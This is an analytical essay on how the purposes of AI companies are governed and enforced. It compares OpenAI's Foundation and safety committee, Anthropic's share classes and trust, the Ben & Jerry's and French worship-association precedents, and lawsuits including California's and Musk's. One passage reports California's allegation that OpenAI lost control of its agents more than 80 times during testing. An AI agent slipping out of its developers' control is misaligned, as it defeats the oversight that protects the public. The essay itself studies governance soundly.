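Anthropic's charitable fund shows that a body can have a lot of money and little control. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic put 846.8 million of its own shares into the fund, about 5 per cent of the company. At the November 2026 offer price of $83, they were worth about $70 billion. The shares carry no ordinary vote, and Anthropic wholly owns the fund. Anthropic's board also decides whether to add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline, as Anthropic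 explained when it announced the fund. Anthropic created the fund to give money away, so the fund doesn't need to be independent of the company, but a safety body with the same structure would need to be.

### OpenAI's Foundation and its committee

After the October 2025 reorganisation, the OpenAI Foundation owned about 26 per cent of OpenAI Group, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the rest. The Foundation also received a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. By September 2026 its stake was worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain.

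The Foundation owns 26 per cent of OpenAI Group, which would not normally be enough to choose the whole board. It can do so because it also holds special Class N stock, which gives it the sole power to appoint directors and the power to remove them. Microsoft owns slightly more of the company but has no such power. It is less certain how long the Foundation will keep these powers. OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and the campaigners want it to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers will continue after the sale.

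The two boards have nearly the same members. In September 2026, every director of the Foundation except Zico Kolter was also a director of OpenAI Group, so nearly all of them would have been voting on their own removal if the Foundation's board had wanted to dismiss the Group's directors. Two directors who have joined both boards since the reorganisation, David Vélez and Robin Vince, also run companies that OpenAI's website lists as customers. Not For Private Gain describes this as a possible conflict of interest. Customers want models that work safely, but they also want new ones early.

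The Foundation's veto belongs to its Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs. The committee oversees how OpenAI Group and the companies it controls handle safety and security when they develop and release models. It can require them to reduce a risk and can halt a release. Kolter has "full observation rights" at OpenAI Group's board meetings and access to information about its safety decisions (Fortune, 2025). The memorandum with California that sets this out names only two people, Kolter and the attorney general, Rob Bonta, so much of the committee's independence rested at first on Kolter.

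Besides the two formal requests for delay that Kolter described at the Musk v. Altman trial, the committee had many times asked for more information before its final review, and waiting for an answer had itself delayed a model. Kolter also testified that the company had not pushed back. This is evidence that the committee has some effect, and the informal delays may matter more than the formal ones, since a company that expects awkward questions has a reason to test earlier. But the lack of resistance is hard to interpret. OpenAI's managers may respect the committee, or the committee may have asked only for delays that barely affected the business. Outsiders can't tell without knowing which models it delayed, for how long and why.

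The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee OpenAI Group. The Foundation had hired people to make grants and run its offices, but by September 2026 it still had no chief executive. The reorganisation terms require OpenAI Group to supply the resources and personnel the Foundation reasonably needs. That is better than no budget, but it means the committee's staff would come from the company it oversees. A committee without its own analysts must also rely largely on summaries by the people whose work it judges. After the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation, but it is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

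The terms also required that, by late October 2026, at least one director besides Kolter sit only on the Foundation's board. In September, no one besides Kolter did. The OpenAI Foundation has since announced the appointment of Paul Christiano, apparently before the deadline. The announcement does not mention the requirement, but Christiano seems to meet it because he will attend OpenAI Group's board only as a non-voting observer. He has also joined the committee.

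Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He is also a senior adviser at the US government's centre for AI standards, where he will now stand aside from all OpenAI matters and all evaluations of models, so the government will lose some of his expertise. Kolter and Christiano are still a small minority on the Foundation's full board. They should have more influence on the committee, because it is smaller and technical knowledge matters most there.

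### Anthropic after the flotation

Anthropic completed its flotation on 20 November 2026, after selling 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The company now has five classes of common stock, only two of which carry a claim on its profits.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share, up to 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
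| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |

The founders' single Class F share decides the general vote, which covers shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Selling more Class A stock cannot dilute that share, and Anthropic warned investors in its filing that Class A votes would not normally change any result. Lichtenberg puts each founder's holding at about 240 million Class A shares. If 846.8 million shares are 5 per cent of the company, the seven founders together owned roughly a tenth of it before the flotation, and they have pledged to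 give away 80 per cent of that.

Shares can be given away without their votes. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found two agreements that permanently let Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, vote the shares of charitable shareholders.

The founders' power has two limits. If no majority of them agrees how to vote the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so public investors could decide a question that divides the founders. The share also disappears once fewer than three of the seven have been left in the founders' company for 90 days. After that, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, and each director will serve for three years. No single yearly election could then replace a majority of a seven-member board, which should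 slow a hostile buyer.

The trust has a majority of the board regardless of the general vote. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) takes the details from the final prospectus. The trust has held its right to four seats since February, although one of them needs an additional approval. Its five trustees, who are separate from the board, serve renewable one-year terms and choose new trustees by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee. Stock exchange rules usually require independent directors in that role, but KSL notes that Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board. The exemption lets Amodei serve on the committee, even though the trust's control is meant to restrain the company's managers.

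A majority of seats also gives the trust less control if it leaves one empty. The seat that was vacant in early October had been empty since a director resigned in May 2026, which left three directors from the trust and three from the shareholders. loops points out that the charter at the time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. For more than four months, he could have decided any vote that split the board along those lines.

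The trust has only indirect influence over any one release, even when all its seats are filled. It elects directors, who must then balance the company's public benefit against shareholders' interests like any other directors. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that Anthropic's filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, credits the trust with the power to block important decisions. That may overstate the trust's power. As loops read the pre-flotation charter, Anthropic had to warn the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, and the trust could then try to stop them through its directors. Such a warning is useful but gives the trust less power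 than the veto held by OpenAI's committee.

The trustees are well placed to resist commercial pressure because they have no financial interest in the company. It is less clear that they can judge a disputed safety test. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health organisation. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems right, though the trustees could choose a director with the knowledge they lack, and the fifth trustee's seat was still vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

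Before the flotation, outsiders could only guess who could overrule the trust. The charter required the trust's consent and a supermajority of several share classes to turn the trust's share into an ordinary one, but loops presumed that the secret trust agreement let some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. Anthropic then published that agreement and the founders' agreement as exhibits to its October filing. After reading the filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them.

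On this reading, the people the trust oversees can overrule it. There is a case for this, because trustees who choose their own successors could prove foolish or captured, and someone would need to be able to correct the mistake. The employees may also care more about safety than most investors do. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described their special stock in advance as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. But the founders run the company and the employees work for it. Employees also lose their special voting stock if they join a competitor, according to Rijo, so a researcher who leaves for a rival in protest loses that vote. The override would be most dangerous if the staff sided with their managers against the trustees, for instance over a delay that threatened the value of everyone's shares.

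None of these classes gives its holders the power that comes from funding the company. Amazon and Google owned 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of Anthropic after the flotation, before the underwriters' extra shares, and neither had an ordinary vote. But suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent, and Google can tie some of its funding to revenue targets. Zinner points out that the existence of such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure. Suppliers may not need to, because Anthropic would still have to meet its financial commitments if its board delayed a model for three months. About $70.7 billion of those commitments fall due in the year from 30 September 2026, or nearly $18 billion in an average quarter.

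### DeepMind and Ben & Jerry's

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind's founders then spent years seeking more independence. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that they had sought a separate legal structure, and had considered a form that nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control the powerful AI they hoped to build. Google ended the talks. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told staff that an ethics board would review their work. Most of the board's members were to be senior Google executives.

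DeepMind was negotiating with Google, its owner, which already paid its bills and could appoint its managers. If Google gave up control, DeepMind could offer little in return beyond the goodwill of researchers who might otherwise leave. The founders were in a better position to ask for legally binding rights before the sale, when they could still have refused to sell.

Ben & Jerry's, the American ice cream maker, did obtain such rights before its sale. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the merger agreement created an independent board with primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. The independent directors choose their own successors. Unilever kept control of finance and operations, and could appoint the chief executive after consulting the board.

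For about twenty years this caused little public trouble. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. Unilever responded in 2022 by selling the Israeli business to the local licensee, who kept selling there. The independent board sued, arguing that the decision fell under the social mission. A judge refused to block the sale, and the two sides settled later that year.

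Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's board disagreed about how to classify a decision on where to sell the company's products. The decision was operational, but for Ben & Jerry's it was also moral, so each side could cite a different part of the agreement. Unilever had the advantage because it could complete the sale while the board was still asking a judge to stop it. A safety body would face the same dispute over classification whenever a company described shortening a test as a schedule change.

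The board sued again in 2024, accusing Unilever of silencing its statements about Gaza. In 2025 it also alleged that Unilever had removed the chief executive, David Stever, over the brand's activism and without the consultation the agreement required. Unilever said it had tried to follow the agreed process. At the end of 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business as a new company, Magnum, which introduced a nine-year limit on directors' terms. This made the independent board's chair ineligible. So a board that picks its own members may still lose them if the owner can change the conditions for serving.

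The OpenAI Foundation has much stronger formal powers than Ben & Jerry's board had, since it appoints the commercial company's directors and can halt a product. But Ben & Jerry's board was more independent of the business and sued its owner, Unilever, several times. It is hard to imagine the Foundation suing OpenAI Group while the same people sit on both boards. The lawsuits also show that independence is limited without operational control, because the board could protest Unilever's actions but seldom prevent them.

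### Who employs the safety researchers

A safety body can have its own board and still depend on researchers who work for the company. OpenAI and Anthropic employ the people who train models to refuse dangerous requests, run the tests and build the monitors. Their managers decide their pay and promotion, and many presumably own shares. A researcher with $2 million in company stock loses $100,000 if a warning about a model lowers the price by 5 per cent. Most researchers would probably still give the warning, but the trustees and committee members who depend on it have no power to protect the researchers who give it.

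In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, according to the Associated Press. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers rejected this account and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the nonprofit evaluator, although talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

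The two public accounts are not enough to settle this dispute. An AI company needs to restrict some information, since details of its security could help a thief steal a model, and a safety researcher can break a reasonable rule. But METR assesses OpenAI, and OpenAI decided on its own whether its employees had spoken to METR properly. Even if it decided fairly, other employees may now hesitate to answer an assessor's questions.

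Putting safety staff in a separate body would take this power away from the company, but it would also separate researchers from the models they need to study. A smaller change would be to require the Safety and Security Committee's consent before OpenAI could dismiss senior safety staff. Similarly, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, advises that a bank's board or its risk committee should approve the removal of the chief risk officer. Such a rule would not protect junior researchers, and the committee would have to judge personnel disputes without knowing the people well. But a dismissal would need approval from someone other than the manager with whom the researcher had clashed.

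Employees can also put pressure on the body that holds the purpose. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, and within days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. The board had clear legal power to remove Altman, but standing by the decision would soon have left the company with almost no staff.

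### Should the two boards share directors?

The best argument for shared directors is that they know what is happening inside the company. A director of OpenAI Group sees the budget, the release schedule and customer complaints, and can tell when managers have left something out of a safety report. Someone who sits only on the Foundation's board hears what the company chooses to report. Shared directors can also act quickly if a deployed model starts to behave dangerously, because they already know its history and can decide to withdraw it the same afternoon without first briefing a second board.

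OpenAI can also defend having the same people on both boards. Its rule on safety and security decisions requires the directors of OpenAI Group to consider only the mission, which is also the Foundation's mission. A person who sits on both boards therefore has the same duty on each when deciding whether a model is safe to release. For a similar reason, the Grande Mosquée de Paris recommends that French associations share leaders.

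But having the same duty does not make a director good at checking his own decisions. Suppose OpenAI Group's board approves a budget in January that depends on releasing a model in June, and in May the committee sees worrying test results. The committee members who approved the budget now have to admit it was too optimistic, and perhaps explain the change to investors they have met. Kolter and Christiano did not vote on the budget, so they have less to defend. The shared directors also have two different duties on most other subjects, so the reorganisation terms require them to attend yearly training on what they owe each board.

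The argument about information is also weaker than it seems. Kolter and Christiano can attend OpenAI Group's board meetings without voting, so a director can learn about the business without being responsible for its results. Observers may hear less in private conversation than full directors, and managers can prepare the important decisions before the meeting starts. But these disadvantages are probably small compared with the drawbacks of having nearly every director on both boards.

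Speed matters mainly in an emergency, and two separate boards can act quickly if either one can stop a model. Both would then have to agree before the company released it again. A slow decision to release is much less of a problem, since the committee exists to delay releases when it has doubts. The company would object that a timid board could block a useful model for months. The company could reduce that risk by giving the board a deadline to state its reasons or let the release go ahead.

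Anthropic has avoided the overlap by keeping its trustees off the company's board, but the trustees then have to work through directors they cannot instruct. In October, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both sit on the board, which has to balance safety against shareholders' returns. A panel of trustees with observer seats and a veto over releases would be closer to OpenAI's committee.

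Separate directors at either company would need far more help than part-time members can give one another. An observer who receives 400 pages of test results two days before a meeting can attend every discussion and still miss the most important result. If the Foundation filled most of its board with outsiders but gave them no analysts of their own, they would rely almost entirely on the company's staff, even though they were independent of its shareholders.

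## Who can enforce a purpose limit from outside

Directors who approved a risky decision may not want to find fault with it, and trustees who rely on the company's staff for information may never hear about it. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that, despite their different structures, all three settle conflicts between mission and money in favour of money. This conclusion is a little too sweeping, since OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has formally asked for two delays, but it is a good reason to look for an enforcer outside the company.

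Outside enforcers differ in who may act, what they can see, what they can order and how often they have acted.

| Enforcer | What they can see | What they can order | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| French prefect | Statutes, accounts and foreign gifts | Loss of future tax advantages, without going to court first | Just over 3,000 worship associations recognised or waiting by 2024 |
| California and Delaware attorneys general, under OpenAI's 2025 terms | Notices, meetings and an annual report | Nothing directly; they must ask a court | No known lawsuit over the terms |
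| State attorneys general, under consumer and nuisance law | Documents they subpoena | Nothing directly; they can ask a court for orders and penalties | California sued OpenAI in November 2026 |
| A founder or donor | Documents and testimony from the lawsuit | Nothing directly; they must ask a court | Elon Musk lost in May 2026 because he sued too late |
| Shareholders of a PBC | The company's reports, and documents from a lawsuit | Nothing directly; they must ask a court | One Delaware ruling, which went against them |

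### The French prefect

Before 2021, a French worship association could choose to ask the prefect for a five-year ruling on its status. The interior minister, Gérald Darmanin, told deputies that the government had wanted to require prior authorisation, but the Conseil d'État persuaded it to choose a milder rule (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 50*, 2021). An association now declares its status, and the prefect may object.

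The text in the Conseil constitutionnel's file lets a prefect object only if the association fails the legal conditions for a worship association or if there is a problem of public order. The prefect must first tell the association and give it a month to reply. If two months pass without an objection, the association has its advantages for five years. The prefect can withdraw them earlier on the same grounds, after hearing the association's side. The association can challenge either decision in court.

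An official's silence therefore counts as approval. This is sensible when small congregations send in thousands of files and most are harmless. It would be a strange rule for a handful of AI developers, because an overworked official could approve a company's status without reviewing its file.

Deputies argued about how often the state should review associations. Julien Ravier proposed every ten years, arguing that associations do not regularly change their nature. Darmanin answered that an association that causes no trouble can start to, and that some existing associations did not fully respect their purpose. A five-year interval is very long for an AI company, though short for a parish. OpenAI released ChatGPT, dismissed and reinstated its chief executive, and reorganised itself in less than three years.

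Another deputy, Pierre-Yves Bournazel, wanted an advisory commission with recognised expertise in religion to help with difficult refusals. The rapporteur, Florent Boudié, objected that the existing commission on religions dealt only with the social security of ministers of religion, and Bournazel withdrew the proposal. Prefects therefore decide without a specialist body. An official who had to decide whether an AI company had tested a model properly could hardly manage without one.

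The prefect mostly sees documents, such as annual accounts and declarations of money from abroad. An association that fails to declare foreign money risks a fine of €3,750, which a court can raise to a quarter of the undeclared sum. The state can also block a large foreign gift if the association's conduct seriously threatens a fundamental interest of society.

Mixed associations are harder to discipline because they have no tax advantages for worship to lose. If one ignores a prefect's formal notice to list worship as a purpose in its statutes, the daily penalty totals at most €36,500 a year.

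Ravier suggested changing the constitution so that religious groups could no longer use the 1901 form. Darmanin replied that the Constitutional Council would strike down any ordinary law that did this, which was why the government relied on incentives. François Cormier-Bouligeon, a deputy who opposed the new right to rental income, protested that secularism was not a deal between the French people and the churches. In practice the 1905 form is very like a deal, and the state can enforce it with little effort because the association wants what the state is offering. Ravier doubted that the groups the government had in mind would want those benefits enough. The Sénat's later finding that mixed associations had not moved to the 1905 form suggests that he was right.

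It is less clear how often prefects have refused or withdrawn the status since 2021. A low number could mean either that associations obey the rules or that prefectures rarely check.

### How far the sanctions can go

The French state used a harsher measure, taxation, against the Jehovah's Witnesses. In the 1990s the tax authority audited one of the movement's French associations, which did not then have the status that would have exempted its gifts from tax. French law taxed a gift made without a notary once the recipient revealed it to the authority. The association had handed over its accounts because the auditors asked for them, and officials treated this as revealing the gifts. They charged 60 per cent tax on gifts received between 1993 and 1996. With interest and penalties, the bill came to more than €45 million.

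The European Court of Human Rights ruled against France in June 2011, in *Association Les Témoins de Jéhovah v. France*. It found that taxing the donations that funded the movement's worship interfered with freedom of religion. A state may sometimes interfere with that freedom, but only under a law whose effects people can foresee, and the association could not have foreseen that opening its books to an auditor would trigger the tax. In 2012 the court ordered France to repay about €4.6 million it had already collected.

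Under the judgment, France could still tax religious groups or withhold tax advantages from them, but a state that uses tax as a sanction must make clear beforehand what will trigger it. This clarity matters for AI companies too, although they could not rely on freedom of religion. A rule that removed a tax advantage whenever a developer "neglected safety" would invite years of litigation over whether the developer could have known what the words meant.

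In July 2022, the Constitutional Council also accepted the new declaration system. It reasoned that a prefect's objection decides only whether an association gets certain advantages. Believers can still hold services through an ordinary 1901 association or simply by meeting. The sanction survived partly because it removes a benefit without restricting the activity itself.

The sanction is milder still because an association that loses the status keeps its past benefits. Donors to the congregation that receives €150,000 a year in gifts for worship can save up to €99,000 a year in tax. If the congregation breaks the exclusivity rule for three years before the prefect notices, its donors keep up to €297,000 in relief, but the congregation becomes less attractive to them from then on. That deters a congregation that expects to collect gifts for decades, but it would do much less to deter a body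 that could gain everything it wanted from one breach.

### The terms OpenAI signed

California and Delaware had a say in OpenAI's 2025 reorganisation because a nonprofit controlled the business and state attorneys general supervise nonprofits. However, no American official renews OpenAI's status every five years. California's attorney general is responsible for protecting charitable assets and making sure charities keep to their stated purposes, even charities incorporated in another state. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, and the Delaware Department of Justice noted that for OpenAI this means all of humanity.

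California's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes an investigation of a year and a half, followed by concessions on charitable assets and safety. Delaware hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis. Both states were in a strong position while OpenAI waited for them to say they would not object. They then had to write down what they wanted for later years, when OpenAI would need them less.

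The memorandum that the California Attorney General signed gives the state several ways to get information about OpenAI. Members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee must be available to meet officials twice a year, and senior people from OpenAI Group must be available every quarter, or more often if needed. OpenAI must provide timely information about its operations before these meetings. It must also publish a report at least once a year and send the state the contract that gives the Safety and Security Committee its right of approval.

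The Foundation must also give California 21 days' written notice before it agrees to any of these changes:

- a change of control of OpenAI Group
- a change to OpenAI Group's mission
- an amendment that removes the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors or materially weakens its special shares
- a move of either headquarters out of California

The notice has to include all the material facts, and the 21 days do not start until it does. California may hire experts to examine the proposal and charge the Foundation for their work.

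All four changes that require notice are changes of structure. OpenAI would have to notify California three weeks before moving its headquarters to Texas, but this clause would not require notice before it resumed a dangerous test or halved its safety budget. The state can ask about such decisions at a quarterly meeting if it already knows enough to ask. It can charge the Foundation for experts only for changes that require notice, so it would presumably have to pay for specialists itself to study a failed test.

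The special shares may also leave a gap. Several of the terms last only as long as the Foundation holds these shares, and the memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give them up. Giving them up would surely count as a change of control and require notice, but the notice would not let California veto the plan. If the state objected, it would have 21 days to persuade OpenAI or find a legal ground for asking a judge to intervene.

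The memorandum sets no fines. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. California agreed not to object on condition that OpenAI's information was accurate and complete, and it reserved all its rights. It could therefore argue that false information had released it from its promise. That argument would be hard to win, because a judge would be reluctant to take apart a company in which others have since invested billions of dollars.

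If the Foundation and OpenAI Group disagree about what staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. This term is strong on paper, but it will matter only if the Foundation's directors ask for more than they want to give as directors of OpenAI Group.

### What critics could check

Not For Private Gain reviewed OpenAI's compliance in September 2026. Its five authors work for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and for Encode AI, and they openly criticise the reorganisation as a major loss for the public. They still gave OpenAI credit where they found evidence for it. Their table covers 20 commitments.

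| Verdict | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The Foundation still holds its special shares |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Officials and OpenAI's leaders meet regularly |
| Partially compliant | 1 | OpenAI reduces risks to teenagers |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Directors consider only the mission in safety decisions |
| Uncertain | 1 | Three committees consist only of independent directors |
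| To be determined | 2 | OpenAI publishes an annual report |

The critics found no clear breach. But their most common verdict is "presumed compliant", which mostly means that they saw no sign of a problem and had no way to look for one. There is no public information about how often the meetings take place or what people say at them. An outsider can check that OpenAI's headquarters are still in San Francisco, but compliance with the safety rule, the most important term, depends on what directors were thinking when they made a decision.

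The reviewers base their doubt about the safety rule on the Hugging Face breach and the warnings before it. These are reasonable evidence of carelessness, but they don't show that directors put profit first, because engineers can misjudge a warning that no director considered. A court would probably want minutes or messages that tied a safety decision to money.

The reviewers also compared two of OpenAI's safety documents. Its Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, sets out when a model is safe to release. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law, SB 53, and with European rules. Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own published framework can face penalties. The reviewers found the new document weaker than the old one. The Preparedness Framework would stop development when a model reached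 a critical level of capability, and it covers models used only inside the company. The newer document drops the stopping rule and applies largely to models released outside the company. On outside testing, it says OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input".

If a state will enforce the rules a company writes for itself, the company has a reason to promise less. French congregations also write their own statutes, but Parliament fixed the one purpose that qualifies for the tax advantages, and a congregation cannot widen it.

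A year after the agreement, other critics accepted in *OpenAI Report Card* that Paul Christiano's appointment on 9 September 2026 settled one of the two undecided commitments, the one about a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board.

OpenAI had published no annual report by the September review, and it is unclear whether it has published one since. The reviewers want the report to cover eight subjects, including what the Safety and Security Committee knew before the breach and whether the committee's rights would survive a stock-market listing. OpenAI need not follow their list, because the memorandum calls for reports "that demonstrate its progress toward its mission" but leaves the contents to the company.

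A coalition that includes the Economic Security Project has asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI lists its shares. It also asked him to examine whether the Foundation's governance and its compliance with the memorandum protect those assets from conflicts of interest. The coalition's members cannot enforce the memorandum's terms themselves. Bonta may consider their requests but does not have to act on them.

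### California's lawsuit

ProMarket's *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose?* (2024) argued that attorneys general were too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since shown that a large state can act fairly quickly after a serious enough incident. California sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November 2026, less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

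The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, after assuring the public that it kept strict control. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported that California wants a judge to order changes in how the company works and make it give up profits from the disputed practices. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He added that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep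 working with the attorney general's office.

The complaint's heading cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not charity law or the 2025 memorandum. The choice makes sense, because California can win by proving that OpenAI misled people or endangered the public, without showing why any director made a particular decision. Unlike the memorandum, unfair competition law also provides for civil penalties.

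But California could have brought much the same case against a company with no mission. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm they attribute to ChatGPT, including harm to children, and those cases do not depend on its nonprofit either. In October, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic has no charity above it for an attorney general to supervise, so consumer law may be a state's main way to act against it. Under consumer law, the charter matters mostly as one more public statement that might be misleading.

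The complaint also raises doubts about how much the state can learn under the memorandum. By California's account, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI may have had legal grounds for withholding some of this. But if California's account is right, an official entitled to quarterly meetings could not get the facts about the most serious incident of the year. California had to ask a judge, whereas a French congregation that answered a prefect this way would risk losing its tax advantages.

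### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million, made the best-known private attempt to enforce its purpose when he sued. His central claim was breach of charitable trust, under which money given for a charitable purpose must go on serving it. He argued that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had broken that trust by building an enormous business on the donations. He also claimed that the two men had unjustly enriched themselves and that Microsoft had helped them.

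Musk's lawsuit sought to redirect $150 billion to a charitable trust and unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk also asked for Altman's removal from the board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

The case depended on whether Musk had sued in time. He filed the lawsuit in federal court on 5 August 2024, and the trust claim had a three-year time limit, so he had to show, roughly, that he neither knew nor should have known of a breach before August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit subsidiary dated from 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least that he had not known of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI lifted its caps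 on investors' profits. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers twice refused to decide the question without a trial because the two sides disagreed about the facts.

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. They did not go beyond the first question on the verdict form, as Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

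Musk said he would appeal. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that this would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact on substantial evidence. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the decision substantive because it meant that Musk had held back his claims to use as a weapon against a competitor. As Murray and Andhov (2026) point out in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had kept to its purpose. They think the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce nonprofit rules, and they expect an appeal, like the verdict, to deal only with timing.

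Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem when an organization drifts from its purpose gradually. OpenAI created a subsidiary in 2019, began charging for a model in 2020 and took a huge investment in 2023. A lawsuit over the first step would have been weak, because the nonprofit was still in control and the subsidiary capped its investors' profits. But by the time the pattern was plain, a court might have found that the breach began years earlier and that the claim was too late. The French renewal avoids this problem because a prefect deciding in 2026 looks at what the association does now and doesn't need to establish when it first departed from its purpose.

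Musk's motives made the case harder to judge because he owns a competing AI business. California's attorney general had declined to join the suit, finding that Musk had not shown how joining would serve the public interest, and worried that he might be trying to use OpenAI's charitable resources for personal ends. PYMNTS links this worry to an unsolicited $97 billion bid for OpenAI by a group that Musk led. A rival can still be right about a breach and have the money to prove it, while a charity worker with the same complaint could hardly have paid for a three-week trial.

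The public did learn from the case, including from Kolter's and Taylor's testimony. *OpenAI Report Card* also credits the pre-trial exchange of documents with revealing business between OpenAI and companies in which its leaders held personal stakes, including a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras. Outsiders thus learned more about the Foundation's oversight from a losing lawsuit than from a year of private meetings with officials. But lawsuits like this can't be relied on for regular disclosure, because this one depended on a plaintiff with a grievance and a billionaire's wealth.

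### Who may sue a public benefit corporation

The Delaware law on PBCs lets shareholders sue over the duty to balance, and only if they own enough. They need at least 2 per cent of the company's shares on the day they sue, alone or together. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2 per cent. For a listed company with a market value of V, the threshold is

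the smaller of 0.02 × V and $2 million.

The two are equal when the company is worth $100 million. The $2 million rule applies to any listed company worth more than that, including every large AI developer.

Listing therefore made it much easier for Anthropic's shareholders to qualify to sue. Judging by the size of its charitable fund, 2 per cent of the company is roughly 340 million shares, worth some $28 billion at the offer price. Before the flotation, only a few very large investors could have met that threshold. Since 20 November 2026, about 24,100 shares would be enough at that price. A foundation could buy them, or a thousand people with $2,000 of shares each could sue together.

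OpenAI Group has not listed its shares. The value of the Foundation's stake in September 2026 implies that the whole company is worth about $770 billion and a 2 per cent stake about $15 billion. The Foundation and Microsoft each own far more than that. The Foundation is unlikely to sue directors who are mostly its own, and Microsoft has a great deal of money at stake in the company's growth. The Associated Press's *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026) reported that OpenAI took the first formal step towards a listing in June. If it completes the listing, the threshold for suing will drop to $2 million there too.

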